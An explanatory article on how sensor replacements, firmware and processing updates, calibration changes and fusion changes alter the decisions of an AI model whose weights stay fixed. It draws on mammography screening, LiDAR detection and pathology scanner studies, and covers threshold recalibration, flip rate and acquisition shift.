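# How sensor, calibration, preprocessing and fusion changes affect a fixed AI model

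## How a change in the sensor chain reaches a fixed model

A trained AI model is a function that takes an input, such as an X-ray image, and returns an output, such as a score for suspected cancer. In a *fixed model*, the weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same when another part of the system changes. The system's behaviour can still change, because the model receives its input through an *input chain*: the sensor, its firmware and calibration, the software that processes the raw readings, the file format, any resizing and scaling, and, where there are several sensors, the fusion step that combines their data. Manufacturers and operators regularly change parts of this chain, often for reasons unrelated to the model, and someone then has to decide whether the system may stay in use.

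### A software upgrade in Grampian

*Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of Mia, a commercial AI product, on three years of routine mammograms from NHS Grampian in north-east Scotland. The 55,916 screens came from five machines of the same model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Mia takes the four standard views of the breasts and returns a score between 0 and 1. A score at or above the *decision threshold* means recalling the woman for further tests. The study was retrospective, so its results didn't affect anyone's care.

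The vendor, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had fixed the threshold beforehand at 0.1117. At that threshold, the *recall rate*, the share of women called back, would have been 47.7%, compared with the screening service's actual rate of 5.0%. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, and calibrated it on an older Hologic machine, but had never evaluated it on images from the Selenia Dimensions.

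The researchers gave the vendor a validation set of 16,204 screens, and the vendor returned a site-specific threshold of 0.2938. At this threshold, the monthly recall rate jumped and stayed high on four of the five units, on a different date for each unit, although nobody had updated the AI. The researchers found the explanation in the image headers, the metadata stored with every medical image, which includes the software version of the machine that produced it. The jumps coincided with an upgrade of the mammography units from version 1.7 to 1.8. The AI's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% under version 1.7 and from 23.8% to 38.6% under version 1.8.

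Results for the first of the two human readers who look at each set of images changed little. That reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it, and *sensitivity* (the share of true cases found) went from 85.4% to 87.9%. Because the units were upgraded on different dates, a change in the women attending would be unlikely to coincide with each unit's upgrade.

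How the images changed is less certain. De Vries and colleagues report only that the update contained several enhancements that may affect image characteristics. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrospective study, quite possibly the one by De Vries and colleagues, in which an upgrade altered image sharpness in a way hardly visible to the eye and the AI's recalls rose about fourfold. De Vries and colleagues put the rise in Grampian at about threefold.

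No single threshold suited both software versions, so the vendor set two, 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images from after it. The table gives the results on the 45,444 screens that the vendor had not used for calibration. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader or the AI does not flag.

| Reader and setting | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
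|---|---|---|---|
| AI, preset threshold 0.1117 | 48.3% | 98.3% | 52.1% |
| AI, 0.2712 before and 0.4319 after the upgrade | 13.0% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Human first reader | 5.4% | 86.1% | 95.2% |

With the new thresholds, the AI missed 21 of the 298 cancers it had flagged at the preset threshold, but it no longer recalled 16,012 women without a screen-detected cancer. Most screening programmes would accept that trade-off. The AI's recall rate was still above 9%, the maximum the UK considers acceptable under double reading.

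### Why a good AUC did not help

Mia's *AUC* on the Grampian data was 0.95, high enough that someone who looked only at this usual summary figure would have approved the system. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 0.1 to every score, or squaring every score, preserves that order and leaves the AUC unchanged, but it changes the number of women who score above the threshold of 0.2938.

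(The 0.95 also pools both software versions, with about four-fifths of the screens coming from before the upgrade. On its own it is weak evidence that the ranking was equally good afterwards.)

*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) shows the same pattern in a more controlled setting. The researchers trained an ordinary image-classification network on mammograms, set its threshold on Hologic images at the point where sensitivity equals specificity, and applied it unchanged to scanners from three other manufacturers. The balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted, although the AUC carried over to all three. The worst result was on an IMS Giotto scanner in Hungary, where Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.295. It rose to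 0.651 after the researchers rescaled the scores to match the Hologic distribution without changing their order. With the badly placed threshold, the network had been losing more than half of its usable performance on that scanner. The researchers also simulated a processing update by sharpening the Hologic images, and the balance shifted suddenly there too.

These two studies are not independent of each other, since Kheiron staff took part in both. In a third study, from another developer, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 women from five NHS screening services (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). The recall rate was 10.9% for images from the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% for images from its predecessor, the Lorad Selenia. They then ran the system silently alongside live screening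 at 12 sites, with thresholds derived from older data. In the first weeks it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the human first readers. The team had to reset the threshold even though the AUC per breast was 0.98, the same as in the retrospective data.

The Grampian study is limited to one AI product at one centre with a predominantly White population. Only 66 of its 450 screen-detected cancers date from after the upgrade, so the vendor needed 35 additional positive cases from one unit to set a reasonably stable second threshold. The study therefore provides strong evidence that recalls rose but little evidence about what happened to sensitivity under version 1.8. It also compares different women before and after the upgrade. Processing the same exposures with both versions would have shown the upgrade's effect directly, but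 nobody did this.

These circumstances are ordinary, though. Mackenzie and colleagues collected header data from 498 mammography systems across the UK in 2023 and early 2024, and found seven versions of the workstation software on the Selenia Dimensions alone. Training data may not cover this variety. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* breaks down a dataset of about 40,000 studies by software version. Selenia Dimensions version 1.7 accounts for 1.8% of the studies, and version 1.8 for 2.5%.

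### The chain as a composition of functions

It helps to write the system as one function inside another:

output = M(P(S(w)))

Here w is the world (a breast, a road, a field), S is the sensor with its optics and settings, P is all the processing between the raw readings and the model's input, and M is the model. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (Oala, Aversa and colleagues, 2022) uses similar notation for cameras and divides P into steps. These include correcting the black level, reconstructing full colour from pixels that each record a single colour, balancing white, correcting colours, sharpening, removing noise and adjusting brightness along a curve. Each step has settings that a manufacturer can change. The paper's formal definition of drift covers only changes in P. It notes that lenses, colour filters and sensor gain also shift the data,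 but its framework does not yet model them.

A validation study measures the composition of M with a particular P and a particular S. Replacing P with P′ produces a different function of the world, which nobody has validated, even if every weight in M is identical. In that case it is true that the AI has not changed, but this is little evidence that the whole system still performs as it did in the study.

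In this notation, a radiologist is a different function from M at the end of the same chain, which is why the human readers in Grampian were such a poor warning signal. Mackenzie and colleagues point out that AI companies mostly design their products for processed mammograms, because hospitals rarely keep the unprocessed data for long, and that manufacturers tune this processing to suit human viewers. A new P′ that looks the same or slightly better to people therefore meets the manufacturer's aim, but M may respond to fine texture or noise that people ignore.

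### Acquisition shift and changes in the population

An *acquisition shift* is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs caused by a change in how the data is captured or processed, not in what is observed. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) defines it formally using three variables: the image X, the prediction target Y, and the patient's true anatomy Z, which nobody observes directly. The image is an imperfect measurement of Z, and an acquisition shift is a change in P(X | Z), the distribution of images that a given anatomy produces. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses the simpler notation x = f(z) for the image, where the shift is a change in f.

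Other kinds of shift change other terms. If the patients are older, P(Z) changes, which Castro and colleagues call population shift. If the disease becomes more common, P(Y) changes, which is prevalence shift. If the disease starts to look different in the body, P(Z | Y) changes. If radiologists begin to label the same image differently, P(Y | X) changes. Several shifts can occur together. In one example from Castro and colleagues, a team trains a tumour-outlining model on research scans from a 3-tesla MRI machine, mostly of older patients, and deploys it in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines. The model's input then contains both an acquisition shift from the weaker magnet and a population shift from the different ages.

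Many papers use "covariate shift" for any change in the distribution of inputs. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) applies the term to both new scanners and new patient demographics, and distinguishes both from prevalence shift. A covariate-shift alert in this sense therefore does not establish that the equipment caused the shift.

The right response to a shift depends on its cause. Suppose a unit's AI recall rate doubles. If new image processing has inflated the scores, raising the threshold is a sensible repair. If the unit has started serving women with twice the rate of cancer, many of the extra recalls are correct, and raising the threshold to bring the rate back down would cause the AI to miss cancers. According to the same 2024 study of shift identification, existing correction methods work for acquisition shift but fail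 when prevalence has changed. Roschewitz and colleagues state that their own rescaling requires roughly the same prevalence before and after the change.

Deployments seldom separate the two as clearly as Grampian's staggered upgrades did. Kelly and colleagues attribute the drift at their live sites to several causes: the thresholds came from data about eight years old, newer machines had arrived, the human readers had become more specific, and cancers were more common in the weeks after the threshold reset than in the weeks before it. It is unknown how much of the excess recall came from the machines. The gap between the two Hologic machine models in their retrospective data is more direct evidence of an equipment effect, although each model imaged different women.

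### How a small change flips a decision

A toy model shows how a sensor change can alter a fixed model's decision. The model takes one input, x, between 0 and 1, computes the score 2x − 1, and raises an alarm if the score is above 0. An input of 0.48 gives a score of −0.04, so there is no alarm. If a technician then adjusts the sensor and its gain rises by 5%, the same scene produces an input of 0.504 and a score of +0.008, which triggers the alarm even though the model's weights haven't changed.

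The example also shows exactly which cases are at risk. The gain change moves the start of the alarm from x = 0.5 to 0.5 / 1.05, or about 0.476 on the old scale. Every case between 0.476 and 0.5 flips, and no others do. A scene at 0.30 moves from −0.40 to −0.37 and still raises no alarm. The damage therefore depends less on the size of the input change than on how many cases lie close to the threshold, on the side from which the change pushes them across. A barely visible difference in sharpness can triple a recall rate if enough women have scores just below the threshold.

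The natural measure of this effect is the *flip rate*, the share of paired cases on which the decision differs between the old and new input chains. A paired case is one scene, patient or object recorded through both chains. Grampian can't provide a flip rate because each woman's case went through only one software version. If the population is stable, a rise in the recall rate from 10% to 30% implies a flip rate of at least 20%, but it doesn't show how many other decisions flipped in opposite directions and cancelled out.

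Accuracy can be misleading because gains and losses in correct decisions can cancel out. For example, a model making yes-or-no decisions on 1,000 paired cases might get 900 right with the old chain. With the new chain, 40 correct decisions become wrong and 40 wrong ones become correct. Accuracy stays at 90%, but the flip rate, the share of decisions that changed, is 8%. In general, the change in accuracy is the gains minus the losses, while the flip rate is the gains plus the losses, each divided by the number of cases. When accuracy doesn't change, the flip rate can be anywhere from zero to the sum of the two error rates, which is 20% here.

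Machine-learning researchers call this effect churn, and they have mostly studied it where the model changes and the data stay the same. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that an update can improve overall performance and still flip individual predictions unpredictably. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) defines churn as the expected disagreement between two models, proves the upper bound just given, and concludes that test accuracy does not reveal churn. The argument applies to any two sets of decisions about the same cases, including those that one fixed model makes on inputs from two different chains.

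The gain example can also leave accuracy unchanged, even though every flip is towards an alarm, if half the cases scoring between 0.476 and 0.5 are actually positive. In screening, far fewer than half will be. Fewer than 1% of the women in Grampian had a screen-detected cancer, so when scores shift upward there, almost all the added alarms are false.

### Harmless changes, shifted scores and lost information

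A change in the chain often leaves the model's decisions essentially unchanged. Kelly and colleagues found broadly consistent performance across machines from Hologic, GE and Siemens, apart from the Selenia Dimensions. But whether a change is harmless depends on the combination of change, model and threshold. In Grampian, for example, version 1.8 caused no problems for the radiologists but substantial ones for Mia.

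A change can also shift the scores but keep their order. In the toy example, the new score is 2.1x − 1, so the old boundary at x = 0.5 now scores 0.05. Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.05 restores every original decision without retraining. Raising the threshold in Grampian from 0.2712 to 0.4319 was a similar but rougher repair, because real processing updates do not shift all images by the same rule.

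The bad case is a change that destroys the order of the scores. Suppose the toy sensor cannot report anything above 1 and the alarm threshold is 0.95. Before the gain change, an input of 0.96 scored 0.92 and raised no alarm, while an input of 0.99 scored 0.98 and raised one. With 5% more gain, the sensor reports 1 for both inputs, and both score 1. No threshold or other adjustment of the score can then separate them. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which leaves the AUC unchanged and so cannot recover AUC lost on the new images.

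Which of these outcomes occurs depends on the model as well as the sensor. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) studied ultrasound elastography, which gauges the stiffness of a breast lump from the speed of a shear wave passing through it. For 385 patients, a physician took measurements with both the original and the updated software. The update raised the average first reading from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second. The researchers had trained several models on other patients' data from the original software, and they applied these models unchanged to both sets of readings. With the update, the AUC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 for a logistic regression and from 0.872 to 0.934 for a model built from many decision trees, but fell from 0.894 to 0.847 for a third model, which they label MARS.

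The new readings evidently still contained the information needed to tell benign lumps from malignant ones, since two models ranked the patients better with them. The third model's fixed function probably handled the larger values badly. A new threshold cannot fix its worse ranking, but converting the new readings back to the old scale before they reach the model might. The drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), so the MARS result is weak evidence. The evidence for the two improvements is much stronger, and they show that an upgrade can help an unchanged model. Even then, the old threshold needs checking because, as Grampian showed, AUC does not measure shifts in the scores.

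## Replacing or upgrading the sensor

A new sensor changes S in output = M(P(S(w))), and its effect is harder to measure than that of new processing software. An engineer can run stored raw readings through two versions of a program and compare the results, but stored readings don't show what a different sensor would have recorded. A clean test requires *paired capture*, which means recording the same cases with both sensors. This is easy with a glass slide of tissue, which can go through several scanners, but hard on a road, because two laser scanners can't occupy the same spot on a car's roof and traffic never repeats exactly. The medical evidence on sensor replacement is therefore cleaner than the driving evidence, although the driving papers report larger effects.

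### What differs between two sensors that do the same job

Spectral response is how strongly a sensor reacts to each wavelength of light. A colour camera reduces the spectrum at each pixel to three numbers, and a camera with different filters produces different numbers for the same surface. Colour correction removes only most of the difference, because two materials that produce the same numbers in one camera may produce different numbers in the other. Brightness readings from LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, also depend on wavelength. The data sheet for Velodyne's *HDL-64E S3* gives a wavelength of 903 nanometres, and a unit that uses another wavelength can report a different brightness for the same jacket or road sign.

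Noise also differs between sensors, partly because light arrives at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, its count varies by about √N, so the relative noise is 2% at 2,500 photons and 1% at 10,000. A sensor with larger pixels produces smoother images, which may cause errors in a model trained on grainy ones.

Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the darkest light that a sensor can record at once. Suppose the old camera records brightness up to 1,000 units and the software maps this evenly onto the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. Two surfaces at 500 and 550 units then differ by about 13 levels. The new camera records up to 4,000 units, so it keeps detail in a bright sky that the old camera lost. But if the software maps the wider range evenly onto the same 256 levels, the two surfaces differ by only about 3 levels. Real cameras apply a brightness curve that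 softens this effect, and the curve usually changes with the camera.

Optics and field of view affect how large and how sharp an object appears. If a 90-degree lens replaces a 60-degree one and the image stays 1,920 pixels wide, the camera captures more of the street, but a pedestrian near the centre who was 100 pixels tall is now about 58 pixels tall.

Frame rate matters most when a model combines several frames. In *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion*, Rist, Triess and colleagues (2026) follow a common practice for sparse LiDAR data and stack the last five scans from a sensor that turns 20 times a second, so the stack covers 250 milliseconds. If a replacement sensor turns 10 times a second and the software still stacks five scans, the stack covers 500 milliseconds, and a car moving at 15 metres per second leaves a trail of 7.5 metres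 instead of 3.75.

### Counting beams on a distant car

Sampling density is easiest to work out for LiDAR. A spinning unit sends out beams at fixed vertical angles, and the returns form a *point cloud*, a set of points in three dimensions. A car 1.5 m high and 50 m away spans an angle of arctan(1.5 / 50), or about 1.7 degrees. Dividing this angle by the angle between neighbouring beams gives the number of beams that hit the car.

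The Velodyne HDL-64E S3 spreads 64 beams over 26.9 degrees, an average spacing of 0.42 degrees, so about four beams hit the car. Velodyne's data sheet *HDL-32E* (2018) gives a spacing of 1.33 degrees for its 32-beam unit. At that spacing an average of 1.3 beams hit the car, usually one and sometimes two. A single row of points contains no information about the car's height. The car has to be within about 16 m of the 32-beam unit for four beams to hit it.

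Beam count is only a rough guide to how many rows of points land on a distant car, because beams can be unevenly spaced. On the 64-beam unit, the upper 32 beams, which are the ones that reach a distant car, are about a third of a degree apart, so probably five of them hit it. The data sheet for Velodyne's *VLP-32C* (2019) gives a resolution of 0.33 degrees for a 32-beam unit, because the unit packs its beams closely near the middle of its view. It also puts about five beams on the car, so a 32-beam unit can produce either one row of points or about five, depending on its spacing.

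Researchers mix up the VLP-32 and the HDL-32E. Rist and colleagues state that nuScenes, a public driving dataset, was recorded with a VLP-32, while *AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025) names the HDL-32E. *GBlobs* (Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2025) lists the dataset's vertical field of view as −30 to +10 degrees, which fits the HDL-32E. For planning a swap from one unit to another, the data sheet is a more reliable source than a description in a paper.

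Changing a sensor's settings can have as large an effect as replacing the sensor. The HDL-64E can rotate 5 to 20 times a second. Faster rotation gives fresher data but widens the horizontal spacing between points, from 0.08 degrees at the slowest speed to 0.35 degrees at the fastest. A car 1.8 m wide, seen from behind at 50 m, spans about 2.1 degrees. If four beams hit the car, it returns roughly 100 points at the slowest speed and 24 at the fastest, so speeding up the rotation has the same effect on the detector as installing a much sparser sensor.

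### Why more detail can hurt a fixed model

Training fits the model's weights to data from the old sensor, and engineers then tune the surrounding software to the same data. Some of the resulting settings discard the extra detail a new sensor provides. For example, many LiDAR detectors divide the ground into cells and limit the number of points kept in each. *GeoPillars* (Dumbre, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) keeps at most eight points per 0.4 m-wide column, which discards 46.6% of the points in range before they reach the network. That cap was chosen to study sparse data, but the same kind of cap can discard points unintentionally after an upgrade. If a cell used to collect six points and a denser sensor now supplies twelve, the network receives only eight of them and can't use the full upgrade.

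GeoPillars also gives the network the point density of each cell. A denser sensor would shift that value across the whole scene. A detector without an explicit density feature may still learn that, at a certain distance, 40 points mean a car and 5 mean a pedestrian. That rule would no longer hold for a sensor with several times as many beams.

This argument is plausible, but the experiments support it less well than one might expect. Malić and colleagues took a detector trained on nuScenes, which has about 25,000 points per scan, and tested it on KITTI, a German dataset with about 118,000. They then threw away growing shares of the KITTI points at random. If the surplus had been confusing the detector, thinning the scans towards the density it knew should have helped. Accuracy fell instead. It also fell for a detector trained on full KITTI scans. In *GBlobs*, then, extra points were a net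 benefit even to a detector that had never seen so many. (Random thinning leaves the pattern of 64 beams in place, so the test doesn't imitate a real 32-beam unit.)

*Physics-Aware Diffusion for LiDAR Point Cloud Densification* (2026) provides similar evidence. The researchers used a generative model to add points to nuScenes scans, then ran two existing detectors on the denser scans without retraining them. Both improved, mostly on small or distant objects. The paper attributes this to the generated points matching the statistics of the detectors' training data. That may be right, since developers often train nuScenes detectors on several stacked scans, but the result is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that more points help.

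So much of the damage probably comes from other differences. Most detectors use each point's position relative to the sensor as input, and these coordinates shift when the sensor's height or the axis convention changes. Malić and colleagues retrained one detector on the same nuScenes data, replacing the coordinates with a description of the local shape around each point. They measured *mean average precision* (mAP), the standard score for object detectors, which runs from 0 to 1 and which LiDAR papers usually multiply by 100. The mAP rose from 21.1 to 37.6 on KITTI and fell from 22.5 to 21.9 on nuScenes. The same change of sensor can therefore reduce two models' accuracy by very different amounts, and their scores on the old sensor don't predict which will do better on the new one.

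### LiDAR models on an unfamiliar sensor

Researchers usually study sensor changes in driving by training a model on one public dataset and testing it on another. Malić and colleagues report the following mAP figures for CenterPoint, a common detector. The baselines match those of MDT3D, an earlier study from 2023.

| Trained on | Tested on KITTI (64 beams, Germany) | Tested on ONCE (40 beams, China) | Tested on nuScenes (32 beams, USA and Singapore) | Tested on Waymo (64 beams, USA) |
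|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 47.4 | 9.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| ONCE | 43.0 | 60.2 | 5.8 | 13.0 |
| nuScenes | 12.6 | 10.7 | 18.4 | 0.9 |
| Waymo | 34.2 | 28.8 | 7.2 | 40.2 |

The fair comparison is between detectors tested on the same dataset, within a single column, because some datasets are harder than others for every detector. On Waymo scans, a detector trained on Waymo scores 40.2 and one trained on KITTI scores 3.0. At face value, the KITTI-trained detector fails almost completely.

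But both datasets come from 64-beam sensors. The detector trained on ONCE's 40-beam scans scores 43.0 on KITTI, close to the 47.4 of KITTI's own detector, while the detector trained on KITTI scores only 9.9 on ONCE. Beam counts cannot explain this pattern. The datasets also differ in country, streets, typical car size, sensor position and the rules for drawing boxes.

Segmentation models, which label every point as road, car, vegetation and so on, show a milder version of this effect. Rist and colleagues measure the overlap between predicted and true labels, averaged over the classes, where 100 is perfect. On Waymo scans, a model trained on Waymo scores 74.7, one trained on nuScenes 45.0 and one trained on KITTI 36.3. On KITTI scans, the model trained on KITTI scores 61.1, and the models trained on the other two datasets score 49.2 and 48.7.

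Rist and colleagues suspect that the scenery, rather than the scan pattern, explains the difficulties with KITTI, since nuScenes and Waymo come mainly from dense cities while KITTI includes highways and less populated areas. They also show that training can make a large difference with the same input scans. When they trained the network to predict which parts of space were empty, in addition to the usual labels, the nuScenes-trained model's score on Waymo rose from 45.0 to 52.5, although transfers to and from KITTI got slightly worse.

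These tests may understate the problem, because the models in both papers receive only the positions of the points and not the brightness of each return. Malić and colleagues explain that earlier work found brightness to harm transfer between datasets, so a commercial detector that uses it could lose more performance.

The most extreme figure, an mAP of 3.6, is also the least informative. Ma and colleagues got it by testing CenterPoint on nuScenes after training it on Argoverse 2, which was recorded with two VLP-32C units. They attribute the failure to the different LiDAR hardware, but their test uses 18 narrow classes, including police officers and children, and under nuScenes' rules the box for a bicycle includes its rider. A detector that had learned different class and box conventions would score badly even if the sensor were identical.

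Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, remove most of these complications. The company TIER IV recorded both datasets in urban and suburban areas of Japan and labelled them by the same rules. The RoboTaxi has a 128-beam LiDAR on the roof and several 16-beam units around it. The RoboBus has several 40-beam and 64-beam units at the front, the rear and the front corners. On RoboBus data, a CenterPoint detector trained only on RoboTaxi data reached an mAP of 53.1, compared with 62.0 for one trained on RoboBus data. The unfamiliar sensors therefore lowered the score by at most 9 points, or about a seventh, whereas results on the public datasets suggested losses of half or more.

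The results by class narrow this down further. The table compares the RoboTaxi detector with one trained on both datasets, again on RoboBus data.

| Class | Trained on RoboTaxi only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| Truck | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| Bus | 36.4 | 86.6 |
| Bicycle | 46.9 | 51.2 |
| Pedestrian | 65.0 | 63.9 |
| Mean | 53.1 | 64.5 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from buses. Without them, the averages are 57.2 and 58.9. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the bus result to the sensors, and a bus may well look very different from a sensor at a low corner than from one on the roof. Another possible reason is that the RoboTaxi detector learned too little about buses from the RoboTaxi data. It scored only 49.7 on buses with its own sensors, and adding RoboBus frames to its training raised that score to 66.4.

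This study still doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware, because the sensor positions and the vehicle also changed. But it is the best guide here to what a fleet operator should expect, which is modest losses for most objects and possibly a severe loss in a single class that isn't visible in the mean. Retraining with a tenth of the RoboBus training data raised the mAP to 61.8. The model is then no longer fixed, but the result suggests that the old weights were close to suitable ones.

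### Medical scanners

When a hospital buys a new scanner, the risk to a fixed model's performance depends heavily on the type of scanner. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports that performance dropped in 11 of the 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanner pair tested. The losses were largest on average for MRI, moderate for X-ray and minimal for CT. The researchers hypothesize that the image depends more on adjustable settings in some of these techniques than in others. This is physically plausible, because CT machines report values on a fixed scale, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000, while the brightness of an ordinary MRI image has no such scale.

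Pathology provides the most direct evidence, because laboratories can rescan the same slide. An early study, *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021), tested a standard method for finding dividing cells on images of 200 breast tumours from four scanners. Models trained on images from the scanner they were tested on had an average F1 score of 0.683, while models trained on one other scanner averaged 0.325. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of detections that are correct and runs from 0 to 1. The losses did not correlate with a statistical measure of how different the images were, so a new scanner that produces similar images may still lower a model's performance.

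Pathology has since moved to *foundation models*, large networks trained on huge collections of slides. The network converts each small image tile into a list of numbers, called features, and a much smaller classifier uses them to make the diagnosis. This broad training has not made scanners irrelevant, as developers had hoped it would. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) reports robustness deficits in all 20 models tested, though its benchmark mixes the effects of scanners with those of laboratory procedures. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) examines scanners specifically, and describes a bias that foundation models did not remove when used to predict a gene mutation from images of lung cancer.

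Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, used paired capture to isolate the effect of the scanner, comparing 14 models on 384 images of breast cancer tissue from five devices. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) summarises a controlled study of identical slides, very probably this one, in which the AUC remained largely stable across scanners but the calibration of the scores shifted. This matches the pattern of the mammography upgrade in Grampian, but with the tissue held constant. The study also found that neither model size nor the amount of training data reliably predicted robustness.

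A short calculation shows why this combination is likely. Let z be the features of a tile and let the classifier compute the score w·z + b, with fixed weights w and b. If the new scanner adds the same offset δ to the features of every tile, the score becomes

w·(z + δ) + b = (w·z + b) + w·δ

If a new scanner adds the same offset δ to the features of every tile, a linear classifier with weights w shifts every score by w·δ. The AUC stays the same, but the old decision threshold is no longer right. If the offset differed from tile to tile, the order of the scores would change as well. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) gives some evidence for a constant offset. For one model, H-optimus-0, and one staining protocol, the features from each scanner formed a cloud of much the same shape. The researchers judged this from a plot, so the evidence is only suggestive.

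*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* also measures more directly how much the features change between scanners. It uses PLISM, a public dataset in which seven scanners digitised the same tissue sections. For each tile, the researchers searched 256 candidates from another scanner for the one with the closest features, and counted how often it was the same piece of tissue. A model whose features did not depend on the scanner would nearly always succeed. Among seven unmodified foundation models, the success rate ranged from 97.8% for H-optimus-0 to 75.2% for Midnight-12k, which matched about one tile in four to the wrong piece of tissue.

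After retraining on matched tiles, all seven models succeeded more than 99% of the time, although the test included scanners left out of the retraining. The images from the unfamiliar scanners evidently contained the information that the original models had failed to use. (The pieces of tissue were the same in training and testing, which makes the task easier.)

A model that is robust to a change of hospital may not be equally robust to a change of scanner, because hospitals also differ in staining and much else. The same paper scores the seven models on how well their features group tissue by disease instead of by medical centre. Virchow2 scores highest on that measure, but it finds the matching tile on another scanner only 85.4% of the time. Phikon-v2 scores lowest by a wide margin, yet its matching rate is slightly higher, at 85.8%. For a scanner replacement, the matching test is more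 relevant than the grouping score, and a test with the actual classifier and threshold is more relevant still.

### Cameras and exposure settings

A model's input can change without any new hardware, because different combinations of camera settings can produce the same overall brightness but different fine detail. Opening the aperture lets in more light but leaves less of the scene in focus. A longer exposure blurs movement. If a pedestrian's image crosses the sensor at 150 pixels per second, it smears over 1.5 pixels in a 1/100-second exposure and 5 pixels in a 1/30-second exposure. Raising the gain avoids both effects but amplifies the noise. A brightness check would not detect these differences.

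Too much exposure destroys information, as extra gain did on the toy sensor, whose output was capped at 1. If the exposure doubles, every part of the scene that previously read above half the sensor's maximum now reads as the maximum. A camera with a wider dynamic range helps if the software passes the extra range to the model.

Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* that object detectors for driving lost significant accuracy on a different camera set-up, and that the loss depended on the detector's design. The set-ups represent different types of vehicle, so the position of the cameras changes too, and the results don't isolate the effect of the sensor.

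| Sensor | What changes in the data | What suffers | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | Points per object, scan pattern, brightness of returns, time covered by stacked scans | Detection and segmentation; in Tanaka and colleagues' test, mainly the detection of buses | Strong that fixed models do worse on unfamiliar data; moderate that the sensor set-up alone costs a smaller share; weak for the hardware apart from its position |
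| Slide scanner | Colour, sharpness, resolution, compression | Placement of the decision threshold; detection of dividing cells in older models | Strong that features and scores shift, from the same slides on several scanners; weak that the shift is a simple offset |
| MRI | Brightness without a fixed scale, contrast, noise | Largest average loss in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* | Moderate: a broad experiment, but a single one |
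| X-ray, including mammography | Contrast, sharpness, noise | Moderate average loss in the same study; recall rates in breast screening | Moderate: Kelly and colleagues found a gap between two Hologic machines, but in different women |
| CT | Noise and sharpness, on a fixed scale of values | Minimal average loss in the same study | Moderate for a small average effect; weak as a guarantee for any one product |
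| Camera | Colour, noise, clipping, blur, size of objects in pixels | 3D object detection | Strong on the physics; weak on the size of the loss from the sensor alone, since Embacher and colleagues changed whole set-ups |

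## Changing calibration or sensor position

If a technician remounts a camera two degrees to the left, its noise, colours and resolution stay the same, but the software behind it may now place every object wrongly. Whether it does depends on the *calibration*, the stored numbers that software uses to interpret a sensor's readings. Writing c for these numbers extends the earlier formula:

output = M(P(S(w), c))

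Sometimes the sensor moves and nobody updates c, and sometimes it moves and someone supplies the correct new c. In other cases only c changes, because someone loads a different calibration file. The raw readings are then unaffected, so a check on the raw images can't reveal the change.

### What calibration describes and where it enters

A camera's *intrinsics* describe its internal geometry. In the simplest camera model, a point that lies X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead appears in pixel column

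u = f · X / Z + u₀

where f is the focal length in pixels and u₀ is the column at the image centre. Real lenses also bend straight lines, so the intrinsics usually include a few numbers for distortion.

*Extrinsics* give the position and orientation of a sensor relative to the vehicle, the robot or another sensor. Software uses them to convert a point from the sensor's coordinates to the vehicle's: p_vehicle = R · p_sensor + t, where R is a rotation and t is the sensor's position on the vehicle.

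*Radiometric calibration* affects the size of the readings, not their location. It converts raw counts into physical quantities, such as the brightness of reflected light or temperature, often with a formula as simple as gain × (count − dark count), where the dark count is the sensor's reading when no light reaches it.

A driving system may use the intrinsics to correct lens distortion in an image before the model receives it, or use the extrinsics after the model runs, to convert a detected box into a position on the road. Many robot models receive only the pixels. Their weights encode the geometry of the training cameras, and they have no input for an operator to specify a new geometry.

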